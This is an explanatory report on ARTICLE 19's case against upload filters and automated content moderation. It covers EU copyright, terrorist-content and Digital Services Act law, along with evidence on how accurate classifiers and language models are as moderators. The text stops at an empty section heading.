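# ARTICLE 19 on automated content moderation and upload filters

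## ARTICLE 19's argument against automated filtering

ARTICLE 19 is a London-based human rights organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression and is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects it. ARTICLE 19 (2024) says it works through nine regional hubs on five themes, including the protection of journalists and human rights in digital spaces. Since 2013 it has opposed laws that make online platforms screen posts with upload filters, software that checks a user's post before or as it appears and can block it. Its main worry is over-removal, where a system aimed at unlawful posts also takes down lawful ones, and the people who wrote them have little means of noticing or contesting the removal.

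### Legal and technical background

ARTICLE 19 judges filters by the three-part test that international law sets for any limit on speech. The test comes from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and ARTICLE 19's *Content moderation and freedom of expression handbook* (2023) illustrates each part with a measure that fails it. First, the limit must be set by law, and precisely enough for people to adjust their conduct. A ban on "spreading rumours" that might disturb general wellbeing fails because nobody can tell what it covers. Second, the limit must serve a legitimate aim from a closed list (the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals). Shielding a religion from ridicule fails because it is not on the list. Third, the limit must be necessary and proportionate, so a state may not use a harsh measure where a milder one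 would do. Prison for defamation fails because an apology, a correction or a civil claim can repair the harm.

Countries differ on when a platform is liable for what its users write. Thailand is at the strict end. ARTICLE 19 recounts that a Thai court convicted Chiranuch Premchaiporn, editor of the news site Prachatai, because she had not deleted an anonymous comment about the king quickly enough. The United States gives platforms near-blanket immunity. The European Union took a middle course, known as conditional immunity, in its E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Under the directive, a host is liable for users' content only if it knows the content is illegal and fails to act. The directive also prohibits general monitoring obligations, which are legal duties to check all users' content for illegality. The two rules support each other, because a host required to check everything could hardly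 claim that it didn't know about illegal content.

Platforms screen posts in two main ways. Hash matching finds copies of previously identified images and videos by comparing a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. A classifier is a machine-learning model that estimates whether new content belongs to a category such as terrorist content. Many classifiers produce a score, and the platform picks the threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more unlawful posts but also more lawful ones. Neither technique can determine whether a post is legal. For example, a hash match can show that a video is a copy of a listed propaganda film, but not whether the person uploading it is a recruiter or a journalist.

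### The 2013 papers and notice-to-notice

ARTICLE 19 first set out its position in two papers published in 2013. One of them, *The Right to Share*, is a set of principles on copyright that grew out of expert meetings in London. Principle 9.1 classes filtering as a serious restriction on freedom of expression, which a state can justify only by strict compliance with the three-part test. Principle 10.3 rejects any duty on intermediaries to monitor their services for copyright infringement. The principles therefore still allowed for a filter that passed the test. ARTICLE 19 used stronger language in *Freedom of Expression Unfiltered* (2016), where it rejected filters and blocking "as a matter of principle" and asked for a legal ban on blanket filtering and for filters that users control. However, that brief dealt with filtering at network level, not with a platform's moderation of its own site.

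ARTICLE 19's other 2013 paper, *Internet Intermediaries: Dilemma of Liability*, is about who should decide whether a post is unlawful. ARTICLE 19 prefers that a court or another independent adjudicator decide, and that hosts be required to remove content only on its order. It objects to the common alternative, notice and takedown, in which a host that receives a complaint must act or risk liability. A cautious host then deletes the post on the complainant's word, usually before the author can reply.

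ARTICLE 19 accepted that courts could not hear every complaint and proposed a fallback for private disputes, notice-to-notice. The host passes the complaint to the author, and a court settles the matter if the author contests it. With the time limits that the organisation suggested when it restated the scheme in 2020, in ARTICLE 19's *Recommendations for the EU Digital Services Act*, the procedure runs as follows:

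1. The complainant sends the host a notice with their name, the location of the material, the date and time of the alleged wrong, and the legal reason for thinking it unlawful. The 2013 version also charged a fee.
2. The host forwards the notice to the author within 72 hours.
3. The author has 14 days to remove the content or file a counter-notice.
4. The host forwards any counter-notice to the complainant within another 72 hours.
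5. The complainant has 14 days to decide whether to go to court.
6. The content stays up unless a court orders its removal. A host that fails to pass on notices, or ignores the court's order, can owe damages fixed by statute.

If the author does not reply, the host loses its immunity and must remove the post or risk a lawsuit. An author who wants to stay anonymous can still contest the claim, and under the 2013 version the complainant must then get a court order to learn the author's identity.

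No step in this procedure needs a filter, since it starts with a person complaining about an identified post. But the time limits add up to 34 days before a contested case reaches a judge, and the post can stay online throughout. That delay may be tolerable in a copyright dispute, but it is harder to defend for bullying, which ARTICLE 19 included in the scheme in 2013. An author who misses the email is also not much better off than under notice and takedown, because the host again has a strong incentive to delete the post.

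ARTICLE 19 proposes a separate procedure for serious crime, in which the police seek a court order for removal. In an emergency, the police could order immediate removal themselves, but a court would have to confirm the order within a period such as 48 hours.

### The critique of automated tools

By 2023 governments were asking platforms to do far more than answer complaints, and ARTICLE 19 had shifted its argument towards the tools platforms used. It had already objected to Article 17 of the EU's Copyright Directive and the EU's one-hour deadline for removing terrorist content. In its handbook, ARTICLE 19 argues that automated tools miss context. A classifier needs clear definitions to learn from, and there are none for "terrorist content", let alone for "support" of a terrorist organisation. Satire, news reports and evidence of atrocities can contain the same words and images as the material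 the tool is meant to detect.

ARTICLE 19's argument relies heavily on two cases. The Syrian Archive, a project that preserves evidence of crimes committed in the Syrian conflict, found that YouTube had removed videos documenting war crimes. In the other case, a media outlet in Sarajevo tried to post a report on Facebook about the judgment against Ratko Mladić, the general whom the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted of crimes including some connected with the Srebrenica massacre. Facebook had wrongly labelled the tribunal a criminal organisation, so its automated system treated the article as promotion of one and blocked it. The error came partly from the wrong label and partly from software that applied it without distinguishing court reporting from promotion. Both cases show that these errors happen and can be grave, but not how common they are.

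ARTICLE 19 also contends that most language tools are less accurate outside English and that biased training data can make a tool unfair to groups that already face discrimination. As an example of bias, it cites an American Civil Liberties Union report that Facebook suspended women of colour in 2017 for posts that white users had published word for word without penalty. This example is weaker than it looks because ARTICLE 19 does not distinguish the software's role from that of Facebook's human moderators.

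ARTICLE 19's last complaint is that mistaken removals are hard to detect. Platforms disclose little about how accurate their tools are or how much they remove by mistake, and upload filters make the mistakes even harder to find. When a platform deletes a published video, viewers may notice that it is missing, and the author may have a link that no longer works. A post that a filter blocks before publication leaves no such trace, so researchers would have trouble counting the mistakes.

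### Why a small error rate matters

Some of the difficulty is arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, users publish 10 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are unlawful. A filter catches 95% of the unlawful posts and wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful ones.

| | Unlawful posts | Lawful posts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 9,890,100 |

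The filter has flagged 109,400 posts, and about 91% of them are lawful. In engineering terms, its recall (the share of unlawful posts it catches) is 95%, and its precision (the share of its flags that are right) is about 9%. Precision is low because unlawful posts are so rare that wrongly flagging 1% of lawful posts produces more flags than catching 95% of unlawful ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the error rate on lawful posts would have to fall below 0.1%.

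Human review, in which a trained person decides on each post the tool has flagged, can repair much of this, but at one minute a post it would take about 1,820 hours. The assumed share of unlawful posts is plausible. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had trained native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. They estimated that 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's rules at the time and 0.025% were violently hateful.

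### What ARTICLE 19 concedes

ARTICLE 19 accepts that platforms can moderate at scale only with some automation, given that users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. It also asks for enough trained human reviewers who are native speakers of the languages they cover. It objects mainly to laws that require automated tools, and thinks companies that use them voluntarily should keep their immunity.

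ARTICLE 19 makes one exception to this. In 2020 it conceded that monitoring for images of child sexual abuse may be compatible with free expression and privacy, provided the category is limited to "incontrovertibly unlawful" material, such as a depiction of penetration between a child and an adult. Its reasons are that the crime is grave and that such an image is unlawful regardless of who posts it or why. It would not extend the duty to monitor to any other material. The exception therefore depends more on the nature of the material than on the quality of the tool. The same hash-matching software that works for these images fails on a terrorist video because the video's legality depends on context, which the hash does not record.

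### Language models as moderators

ARTICLE 19 wrote in its August 2023 handbook that the tools were not advanced enough to tell legal from illegal content reliably "and may never be". Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have since come into use in moderation, and they are much better than older classifiers at interpreting a post in light of written rules. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) saw their grasp of context as perhaps their main advantage. She still expected them to remove too much in some places and too little in others, and cited a 2024 system that correctly passed 92.3% of acceptable posts but caught only 43.1% of those that broke the rules.

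Newer models do better overall, but not at avoiding wrongful flags. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand and tested how well several models applied Bluesky's policy to them. On 1,000 randomly drawn posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had 0.31 and 0.58. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, meaning that it flagged nothing wrongly but missed 88% of the posts that broke the rules. Gemini scored nearly three times as high as Bluesky's system on a measure that combines precision and recall, but only because it caught more violations. It is the worse of the two for someone chiefly concerned with over-removal, because it also flagged posts that broke no rules.

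Based on these figures, Gemini wrongly flagged a little over 1% of acceptable posts and GPT-5.6 more than 3%, so the 1% in the illustrative example is, if anything, low. The exact numbers are uncertain because the random sample held only about two dozen harmful posts. But the rest of the benchmark clearly shows the effect of rarity. Gemini's precision rose to 0.88 among posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, most of them correctly.

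Two of Majumdar and colleagues' findings weaken ARTICLE 19's argument. The models flagged posts about half as often when given detailed rules instead of only category names, so some over-removal comes from poor instructions. No model flagged any of 1,000 posts from verified news organisations, universities, charities and public bodies. That is encouraging for journalism, but the researchers chose these accounts because they expected little harmful content there, and footage of atrocities would be a harder test.

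Results for hate speech are much worse, and they vary by language. Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used classifiers on their representative day of Twitter posts. Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, performed best in all eight languages. The table gives its average precision, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a tool ranks hateful posts above the rest across all thresholds. Random ranking would score about 0.003 overall.

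| Language | Hateful tweets among 30,000 | Average precision of best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.31 |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.28 |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.21 |
| German | 74 | 0.12 |
| English | 58 | 0.11 |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.08 |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.08 |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.02 |

English scored in the lower half, which does not fit ARTICLE 19's claim that tools work best in English. The clearer divide is between European languages and the others. The rarity of hateful tweets does not fully explain this divide, since Turkish had almost five times as many as Portuguese but a tenth of the score. These classifiers are older, but Tonneau and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1, which caught a high share of hateful tweets only with very low precision. Many of the tweets that the classifiers wrongly flagged were merely rude, and others quoted hate to discuss it, which is the confusion ARTICLE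 19 describes.

Studies on prepared test sets report far higher numbers. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports combined precision-and-recall scores of 0.87 for English, 0.85 for Spanish and 0.81 for Urdu, using models that are now old. Tonneau and colleagues warn that success on curated benchmarks does not carry over to live platforms, where merely offensive posts are far more common. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that accuracy in tests across fifteen African languages depended heavily on the language, and that most safety evaluations leave out text that mixes languages. Local effort can narrow the gap. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier for Singapore's English, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil that outperformed several commercial systems across 17 benchmarks.

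The charge of bias also applies to the language models that researchers have tested. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) gave eight models 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes reclaim as terms of pride or friendship. None reliably agreed with annotators from those communities, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions to the instructions changed how the models justified their decisions more than the decisions themselves. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much less capable than the best of 2026, so the result may not hold for current ones.

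Other errors are cruder. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) found that every language model it tested was prone to flag harmless comments that addressed someone as "you". Two of Anthropic's Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, flagged 22% and 27% of online comments as toxic, compared with 7.6% in the reference labels. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports an average false-alarm rate of 33% for general-purpose models. Models built specially for moderation raise fewer false alarms than that, but they can miss more. One model with a low false-alarm rate in that study did not flag a slur-free statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

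On this evidence, the first half of ARTICLE 19's claim still holds for hate speech, because a tool that removed posts without human review would either delete a great deal of acceptable speech or leave up much of the hate. The second half, "may never be", is harder to defend as a statement about technology, given how much the models have improved since 2023. It makes more sense as a statement about the categories, since the annotators whom Tonneau and colleagues trained agreed only moderately on what was hateful, and a model can't match a standard that people don't share. These studies also measure agreement with a platform's rules or a researcher's definition, not whether a post is legal. A court would also consider the speaker's intent and the likely effect.

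### The case for some filtering

Governments have answered ARTICLE 19 since the beginning by arguing that platforms have the technical means and the money to stop illegal content, and that they should bear some of the burden because they profit from what users post. ARTICLE 19 set out both arguments in 2013. It replied that having the means to delete a post does not qualify a company to judge it, and that decisions about fundamental rights belong to independent courts as a matter of principle. This reply applies even to a legally required filter that never makes a mistake, though a low enough error rate may satisfy people who reject the reply.

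The opposing case is stronger now that there are figures for what happens when platforms do little. Tonneau and colleagues found that 80% of hateful tweets were still online five months after posting, and that violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Wisniak points out that people who face unchecked abuse, especially women and minorities, often censor themselves or leave, so a count of wrongful removals alone leaves out the people silenced by abuse.

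The European Court of Human Rights has given this side some support. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), its Grand Chamber held that France had not violated the freedom of expression of Julien Sanchez, a French politician convicted for leaving other people's hateful comments about Muslims on his public Facebook wall. The judges also remarked that a minimum of moderation after publication, or of automatic filtering, would be desirable to identify clearly unlawful comments quickly, even where no victim had complained. This is at odds with a procedure like notice-to-notice, which begins only after a complaint. But the case concerned a politician's liability for his own page. The court did not order anyone to install a filter, and its remark was about clearly unlawful comments, which a tool is most likely to identify correctly.

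A workable compromise may be for software to pick out posts for people to judge, as Tonneau and colleagues propose. Although the classifiers performed poorly, about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% they scored highest. In the researchers' simulation, preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate in English this way would cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. ARTICLE 19 could accept much of this as a platform's own practice, but it would still object to a law requiring the platform to scan every post to find the ones to review.

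## Copyright filters and terrorist content removal in the EU

The EU has twice come close to requiring filters by law. Article 17 of its 2019 Copyright Directive does not mention filters, but the liability it places on large platforms leaves them few other options. Early drafts of the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content would have let national authorities order hosts to search for such content. ARTICLE 19 opposed both measures and had more success against filters in the second.

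### Article 17 and the 2017 letter

Under conditional immunity, a platform could wait for a complaint before dealing with a pirated song. Article 17 (Article 13 in the drafts) ends this for commercial platforms that store and promote large amounts of user uploads. These platforms need a licence for the copyrighted works their users upload. Without one, they are liable unless they can show that they made "best efforts" to get a licence and to keep out the specific works that rights holders had identified. They must also remove infringing copies promptly after a notice and make best efforts to stop them from reappearing. Platforms less than three years old with a turnover below €10 million have lighter duties.

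Large platforms cannot check uploads by hand against a list of notified works, so in practice they have to compare fingerprints automatically. Fortune (2019) reported that the European Parliament had voted 348 to 274 for the directive, and predicted that the new liability would push all but the smallest platforms to install filters. Fingerprints miss context, which matters here too because copyright law may allow a parody or a review to use a song.

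ARTICLE 19 opposed Article 17 mostly in coalition with other groups. In October 2017, it and 56 other organisations signed an open letter asking the EU to delete the article. European Digital Rights (EDRi), one of the two groups behind the letter, published it in *Civil society calls for the deletion of the #censorshipmachine* (2017). The signatories argued that legal uncertainty would force platforms to monitor and filter everything, and that platforms afraid of liability would delete too much.

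Their legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), a Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic, indefinitely and at its own expense. In *Netlog* (2012), the same society wanted a similar filter on a social network. The Court rejected both filters because they amounted to general monitoring and failed to strike a fair balance between copyright and other rights, including users' freedom to share and receive information. The letter concluded that the Court would almost certainly reject a law with the same effect, just as it had annulled the Data Retention Directive in 2014.

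That was too confident, because both cases concerned open-ended filters covering a society's whole catalogue, including future works. A law limited to works that rights holders have identified is easier to defend. The signatories were also attacking the Commission's 2016 draft, which had fewer safeguards than the final text. For example, EDRi had listed Wikipedia and Dropbox among the services affected, but the final directive exempts non-profit encyclopedias and storage services that people use for their own files.

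### The rights holders' case and the Court's answer

Rights holders thought that the old rules let platforms profit from work they had not paid for. The British Copyright Council, in *MEPs approve copyright directive* (2019), welcomed the vote as confirmation that platforms are responsible for the copyrighted content they make money from. The European Parliament said that the directive would strengthen creators' position in negotiations with internet giants. This is plausible, because a platform that is liable for every unlicensed song has a much stronger reason to buy licences than one that only has to delete songs on request. The 2017 letter does not address this point. ARTICLE 19's notice-to-notice procedure would give rights holders even less leverage, because contested material stays online until a court rules.

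Supporters also denied that the directive would restrict speech. According to CREATe's *JURI approves copyright reform text*, Axel Voss, the member who steered it through Parliament, promised that "freedom of expression is not touched". The Court of Justice disagreed with him but upheld the law.

In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), Poland asked the Court to annul the best-efforts duties. In April 2022, the Court accepted that platforms with many uploads can meet those duties only by screening files in advance with automatic tools. At the hearing, the EU institutions could not name an alternative. The Court held that this screening limits freedom of expression and that the EU legislature, not the platforms, is responsible for the limit.

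It then found the limit justified because of the safeguards in Article 17. Platforms must not block lawful uploads, so a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Platforms have to look only for works that rights holders have identified to them with the necessary information. Nobody can require them to block an upload if they would need to make an independent legal assessment to know it was unlawful. When a platform blocks an upload, the user must have access to a complaints procedure with human review and to the courts.

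The judgment therefore bore out the letter's prediction that Article 13 would lead to filters and its claim that filters restrict expression, but not its claim that such a law must be invalid. *Scarlet Extended* and *Netlog* are now the source of a condition that filters have to meet. The argument about general monitoring also failed, because the Court counted the directive's own ban on general monitoring among the safeguards. That is the least convincing part of the judgment, since a platform still has to compare every upload with the list to find the notified works.

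The Court did not say how many mistakes an adequate filter may make. It would probably accept a filter that blocks only near-complete copies of a film, but probably not one that blocks every video containing ten seconds of a song. The directive provides for a Commission review no earlier than 7 June 2026. Figures on how often platforms block quotations and parodies would be especially useful for that review, because the Court assumed that platforms can avoid blocking them.

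### What ARTICLE 19 asked for on terrorist content

ARTICLE 19 campaigned under its own name against the Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which the Commission had proposed in 2018. In March 2020, while the EU institutions were still negotiating, it published *Comments on leaked draft Terrorist Content Regulation*, calling the draft "extremely regressive" but supporting many of the European Parliament's amendments. The table compares its main requests with Regulation 2021/784, which the EU adopted in April 2021.

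| Issue | ARTICLE 19's request | Regulation as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Public posts only, not private messages | Content disseminated to the public only |
| Definition | Intent to incite and a real risk of an attack; no vague terms such as "glorifying" | Includes glorification |
| Exemptions | Journalism, education, research and art | Granted, along with polemical views in public debate |
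| Who orders removal | A court or independent adjudicator | An authority chosen by each member state |
| Deadline | About seven days; immediate in emergencies, with a court confirming the order within about 48 hours | One hour |
| Cross-border orders | A way for users to challenge them, or a public advocate for rights | The authority in the host's country can review them, including at the user's request |
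| Measures against further uploads | Only by court order, and only for content identical to what a court has ruled unlawful | Compulsory for "exposed" hosts, which choose the measures; automated tools not compulsory |
| Automated tools | They may detect content, but people decide on removal | Human oversight and verification as a safeguard |

Much of the evidence on how these rules work comes from *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). At the Commission's request, FRA interviewed 62 people from public authorities, hosting companies, civil society and universities. The interviewees came from a limited number of countries, and FRA does not claim they are representative. The study is good evidence of the problems practitioners run into, but it can't show how much lawful content has been removed under the Regulation.

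ARTICLE 19 objected that the definition of terrorist content required only that a post create a danger that someone "may" commit an offence. It preferred "likely", which suggests a probability above one half. It also worried about live footage, pointing out that nobody had treated the live broadcasts of the attacks on the World Trade Center as terrorist material. It wanted the law to distinguish an attacker's own video, made to inspire others, from footage by victims, bystanders or reporters. The Regulation kept "may" and still mentions live transmissions in its preamble, although the exemption for journalism covers much of what concerned ARTICLE 19. FRA found that authorities struggle most with glorification, and advised the Commission to consider reviewing that part of the definition.

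ARTICLE 19 wanted courts to decide on the removal of terrorist content too. Spanish courts already issued these removal orders, and ARTICLE 19 feared that the EU would encourage other countries to leave the decision to the police. That has largely happened, as FRA reports that most of the authorities that can issue orders are law enforcement or intelligence agencies.

### The one-hour deadline

ARTICLE 19 argued that nobody can make a balanced assessment of a post in an hour, since incitement depends on context. It also cited Facebook's objection that a fixed deadline makes companies treat every request as equally urgent instead of dealing with the most serious first. The Regulation largely leaves the assessment to the authority, which decides that the content is terrorist. The host can delay removal only for limited reasons, such as an obvious error in the order or a technical obstacle,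 and can contest the substance of the decision only after removing the post.

One company in FRA's study removes the content first and reviews it afterwards. Some large companies try to review it first but said that the one-hour deadline makes this difficult, and that they often have to remove a post before the authority has answered their questions. Smaller companies may not try at all, because they fear fines or assume that the authority is right.

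There is a good case for speed when an attack is under way or has just happened. The gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, streamed his 2019 attack live, and interviewees in all of FRA's groups accepted that such footage has to come down quickly; a week would be much too long. ARTICLE 19's emergency procedure could deal with these cases, so the dispute is over which rule should apply to everything else. Here FRA's evidence supports ARTICLE 19, because it does not suggest that every post needs to come down within an hour. Some officials told FRA that a delay of up to 24 hours was acceptable, and others sometimes spend time collecting material before sending hosts a batch of orders together.

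### Specific measures and "equivalent" content

The Commission and the Council, which represents the member states, had wanted "proactive measures" to detect terrorist content and stop people from uploading it again. If a host and an authority could not agree on the measures, the authority could have imposed them. The Regulation is milder. An authority can declare a host "exposed" to terrorist content, for example after two final removal orders in 12 months, and the host must then take specific measures of its own choosing. This requirement must not amount to a general monitoring obligation, and the Regulation explicitly does not require hosts to use automated tools.

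ARTICLE 19 had seen similar language in the leaked draft and still expected "the widespread use of filters in practice". Much as in the argument about Article 17, it reasoned that a host that must show results will filter even if the law does not mention filters. FRA found the same incentive. A company may remove more than it needs to so that no authority declares it exposed to terrorist content, and a company already declared exposed may turn to more intrusive tools. This is evidence of pressure to filter, but it does not show how many filters are in use, and large platforms were already using automated detection before the Regulation.

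ARTICLE 19 was also worried about a 2019 judgment, *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (C-18/18). An Austrian politician had sued over a Facebook post that insulted her. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove posts identical to one it has ruled unlawful, and "equivalent" posts, which convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. The order must be specific enough that the host can rely on automated search tools and need not make an independent assessment. The Court later used the same idea in the Polish copyright case to limit what filters may block.

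In the Austrian case, a court had at least ruled on the original insult. ARTICLE 19 feared that under the terrorism law, a police force could order a host to look for content "equivalent" to something no judge had seen. It therefore asked that the court that ruled on the original also define what counted as equivalent. The definition matters because deciding that two different videos have the same meaning takes a classifier or a person, not just hash matching.

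ARTICLE 19's preferred limit also has a weakness, because its point about context applies just as much to an identical copy of a film that a court has ruled unlawful. The proposal makes sense only if, as ARTICLE 19 also asks, tools detect content and people decide whether to remove it.

### Removal orders and referrals since 2022

The Regulation took effect in June 2022, and authorities made little use of it at first. *Report on the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online* (Pingen, 2024) puts the number of removal orders at about 350 by the end of 2023. The European Commission concluded in early 2024 that the Regulation had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content, but it based this conclusion on information from the member states, Europol (the EU's police agency) and the hosts.

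Use of removal orders has since grown. The Commission's November 2026 evaluation counted more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026). As of April 2025, hosts had taken the content down in 92% of cases. That figure measures compliance and doesn't show whether the orders were justified. Use also varies by country. The Irish police issued only one order in 2025, their first, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

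Over the same period, authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals, or about 56 for every removal order. A referral is a request that the host check a post against its own terms and conditions. In 2020, ARTICLE 19 warned that referrals let the police bypass the legal process, and asked that authorities publish detailed figures on them. The EU left referrals out of the Regulation, so its safeguards do not apply to them. Authorities do not have to give reasons for a referral, and a user whose post is removed can use only the platform's ordinary complaints procedure.

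Officials told FRA that they prefer referrals because they are quicker and need less paperwork. Several added that hosts have become more responsive now that a binding order may follow. Half of the company representatives also preferred referrals. But a request backed by the threat of an order is not entirely voluntary. These informal requests now cover far more content than the one-hour orders that ARTICLE 19 and its allies later challenged in court.

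Europol told FRA that about 84% of the removal orders sent through its platform up to March 2025 targeted jihadist content and about 13% targeted right-wing extremist content. Officials said that jihadist material is easier to identify because it often comes from organisations on official terrorist lists, while the far right relies more on memes and irony. FRA concluded that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal, partly because Arabic phrases are easy to misread out of context.

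ARTICLE 19 suspects that removal orders in some countries are politically motivated. In *France*, ARTICLE 19 and its partners pointed out that German authorities had issued 249 of the EU's first 349 orders after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, during a crackdown on pro-Palestinian speech in Germany. The concentration is striking, and several of FRA's interviewees also said that orders after the attack had mainly targeted pro-Palestinian content. However, orders would also surge if terrorist propaganda increased after a major attack. Only examining the removed posts could show which explanation is right, and the authorities' public reports contain too little detail for that.

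### The challenge in France

ARTICLE 19 joined five other organisations, including the French group La Quadrature du Net, in challenging the decree that applies the Regulation in France. The decree makes a police cybercrime office responsible for removal orders. The organisations mainly objected to the Regulation itself, which only the Court of Justice can annul, so they asked the French court to refer the question to it. The Conseil d'État (2025), France's highest administrative court, refused and dismissed the case on 16 June 2025.

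The Conseil d'État rejected most of the objections that ARTICLE 19 had raised in 2020. It found the definition of terrorist content precise enough, given the exemptions and the authority's duty to explain each removal order. It also found that neither the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights nor the European Convention on Human Rights requires that authority to be independent of the government. It acknowledged that one hour is too short for anyone to get a court to suspend an order before the host carries it out. But it considered the deadline justified by the immediate danger of terrorist content, and pointed out that hosts and authors can go to court afterwards.

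Under France's own procedure, a host or author has 48 hours to challenge an order, and a single judge then has 72 hours to decide. This is similar to the timetable ARTICLE 19 proposed for emergencies, but ARTICLE 19 wanted a court to confirm every emergency order, while in France a judge reviews an order only if someone challenges it.

FRA found that nobody in the EU had yet used the right to challenge a removal order in court, so the remedy that the Conseil d'État relied on had not been tested. This may be because the orders have been correct, and FRA found that authorities try to target only clear cases. But it also found that a post about current events loses its value before a court can restore it, that an author may have to sue in another country, and that some authors may never learn why their post disappeared.

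ARTICLE 19 and its partners accused the Conseil d'État of taking over a decision that belongs to the Court of Justice. The accusation is only partly fair, because since its *Foto-Frost* judgment of 1987 the Court of Justice has allowed national courts to reject a challenge to an EU law as unfounded, though not to declare the law invalid. The Conseil d'État's view that the case raised no serious difficulty is harder to accept, given that France's Constitutional Council had struck down a one-hour removal rule in 2020.

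The organisations have promised to look for another case that could reach the Court of Justice. Change could also come through legislation. eucrim's *Commission Presents New ProtectEU Counterterrorism Agenda* reports that the Commission announced a possible revision of the Regulation in early 2026. FRA has suggested letting hosts with well-founded doubts about an order contest it before they remove the content, and requiring hosts to tell authors why their content was removed, without waiting to be asked.

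## The EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is the EU's general law on how online services deal with illegal content. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It keeps the liability rules of the E-Commerce Directive and adds duties that increase with the size of the service. The strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU), which the European Commission supervises itself. Unlike the copyright and terrorism laws, the Act mostly regulates how platforms make decisions about content. ARTICLE 19 at first doubted that Europe needed such a law. It now defends the Act, although lawmakers did not adopt its position on some of the central rules.

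### The 2020 recommendations

In April 2020, before the Commission published a draft, ARTICLE 19 made ten recommendations for the Act. It rejected the platform laws then emerging in Germany, France and the EU because they made companies into censors, encouraged upload filters and set very short deadlines. It considered the existing rules "largely fit for purpose", but accepted that large companies had been unwilling or too slow to protect users' rights, and that an independent regulator could oversee how they moderate content.

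Many of the recommendations are about incentives. ARTICLE 19 wanted to keep conditional immunity because it expected platforms without it to either delete as much as possible or stop moderating. It also asked for a "Good Samaritan" rule, so that platforms would not lose immunity just for moderating in good faith. It wanted to keep the ban on general monitoring and extend it to softer duties with the same effect, such as "best efforts" or supposedly voluntary measures that a company can refuse only at the risk of heavy sanctions. The only exception to the ban was for images of child sexual abuse.

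ARTICLE 19 wanted the law to deal only with illegal content, because it considered "harmful" too vague to enforce fairly. If lawmakers included lawful content anyway, it said, the regulator should check only that platforms' rules were transparent and that users could appeal. It also wanted companies to give reasons for their decisions, report the outcome of appeals, and publish the false positive and false negative rates of their detection tools. It opposed numerical targets for removals, because a company can meet them by deleting more lawful posts.

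The most ambitious proposal was to separate moderation from hosting. Regulators could make dominant platforms open their systems to outside companies, and new Facebook users would choose which company moderates what they see. Facebook could be an option but not the default. Users would have an alternative to a filter they distrusted, but only for lawful content, since the host would still have to remove illegal posts for everyone. Competing moderators might also buy the same classifiers.

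### What *Watching the Watchmen* changed

ARTICLE 19 published *Watching the watchmen* (2021), a longer policy statement, while the EU was negotiating the Act. Its earlier approach, which it called "light regulation", let platforms keep their immunity and expected them to write rules compatible with human rights. It now thought this model "unsustainable" because the biggest platforms were so large and had failed to respond to criticism. Its examples were Facebook's handling of the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar, YouTube's position on hate speech, and relentless attacks on women journalists on Twitter. Most of these examples concern platforms doing too little about abuse, whereas ARTICLE 19 objects to filters because they remove too much.

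Despite this diagnosis, ARTICLE 19 kept most of its 2020 recommendations and added a new first one, that states should "refrain from unnecessary regulation of online content moderation". It was still not convinced that a regulator should oversee online content. It feared that governments would use regulators to control information, and that a regulator responsible only for procedure would soon be deciding whether platforms should install filters. It preferred competition law and Social Media Councils, independent bodies that would hold platforms to human rights standards. But it considered more regulation "all but inevitable" and set out the safeguards that any new law should contain.

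The clearest change was to the proposal for separating services. In 2020 ARTICLE 19 wanted users to choose who moderated their content, but now it wanted them to choose who curated their feeds by ranking and recommending posts. This is easier to put into practice, but it leaves the platform in charge of removals, so it does little for someone whose posts a filter keeps blocking. ARTICLE 19 reissued the policy with the same ten recommendations in January 2023, after the EU had adopted the Act, so its formal policy remained more sceptical of regulation than its later public statements.

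### The 2022 negotiations

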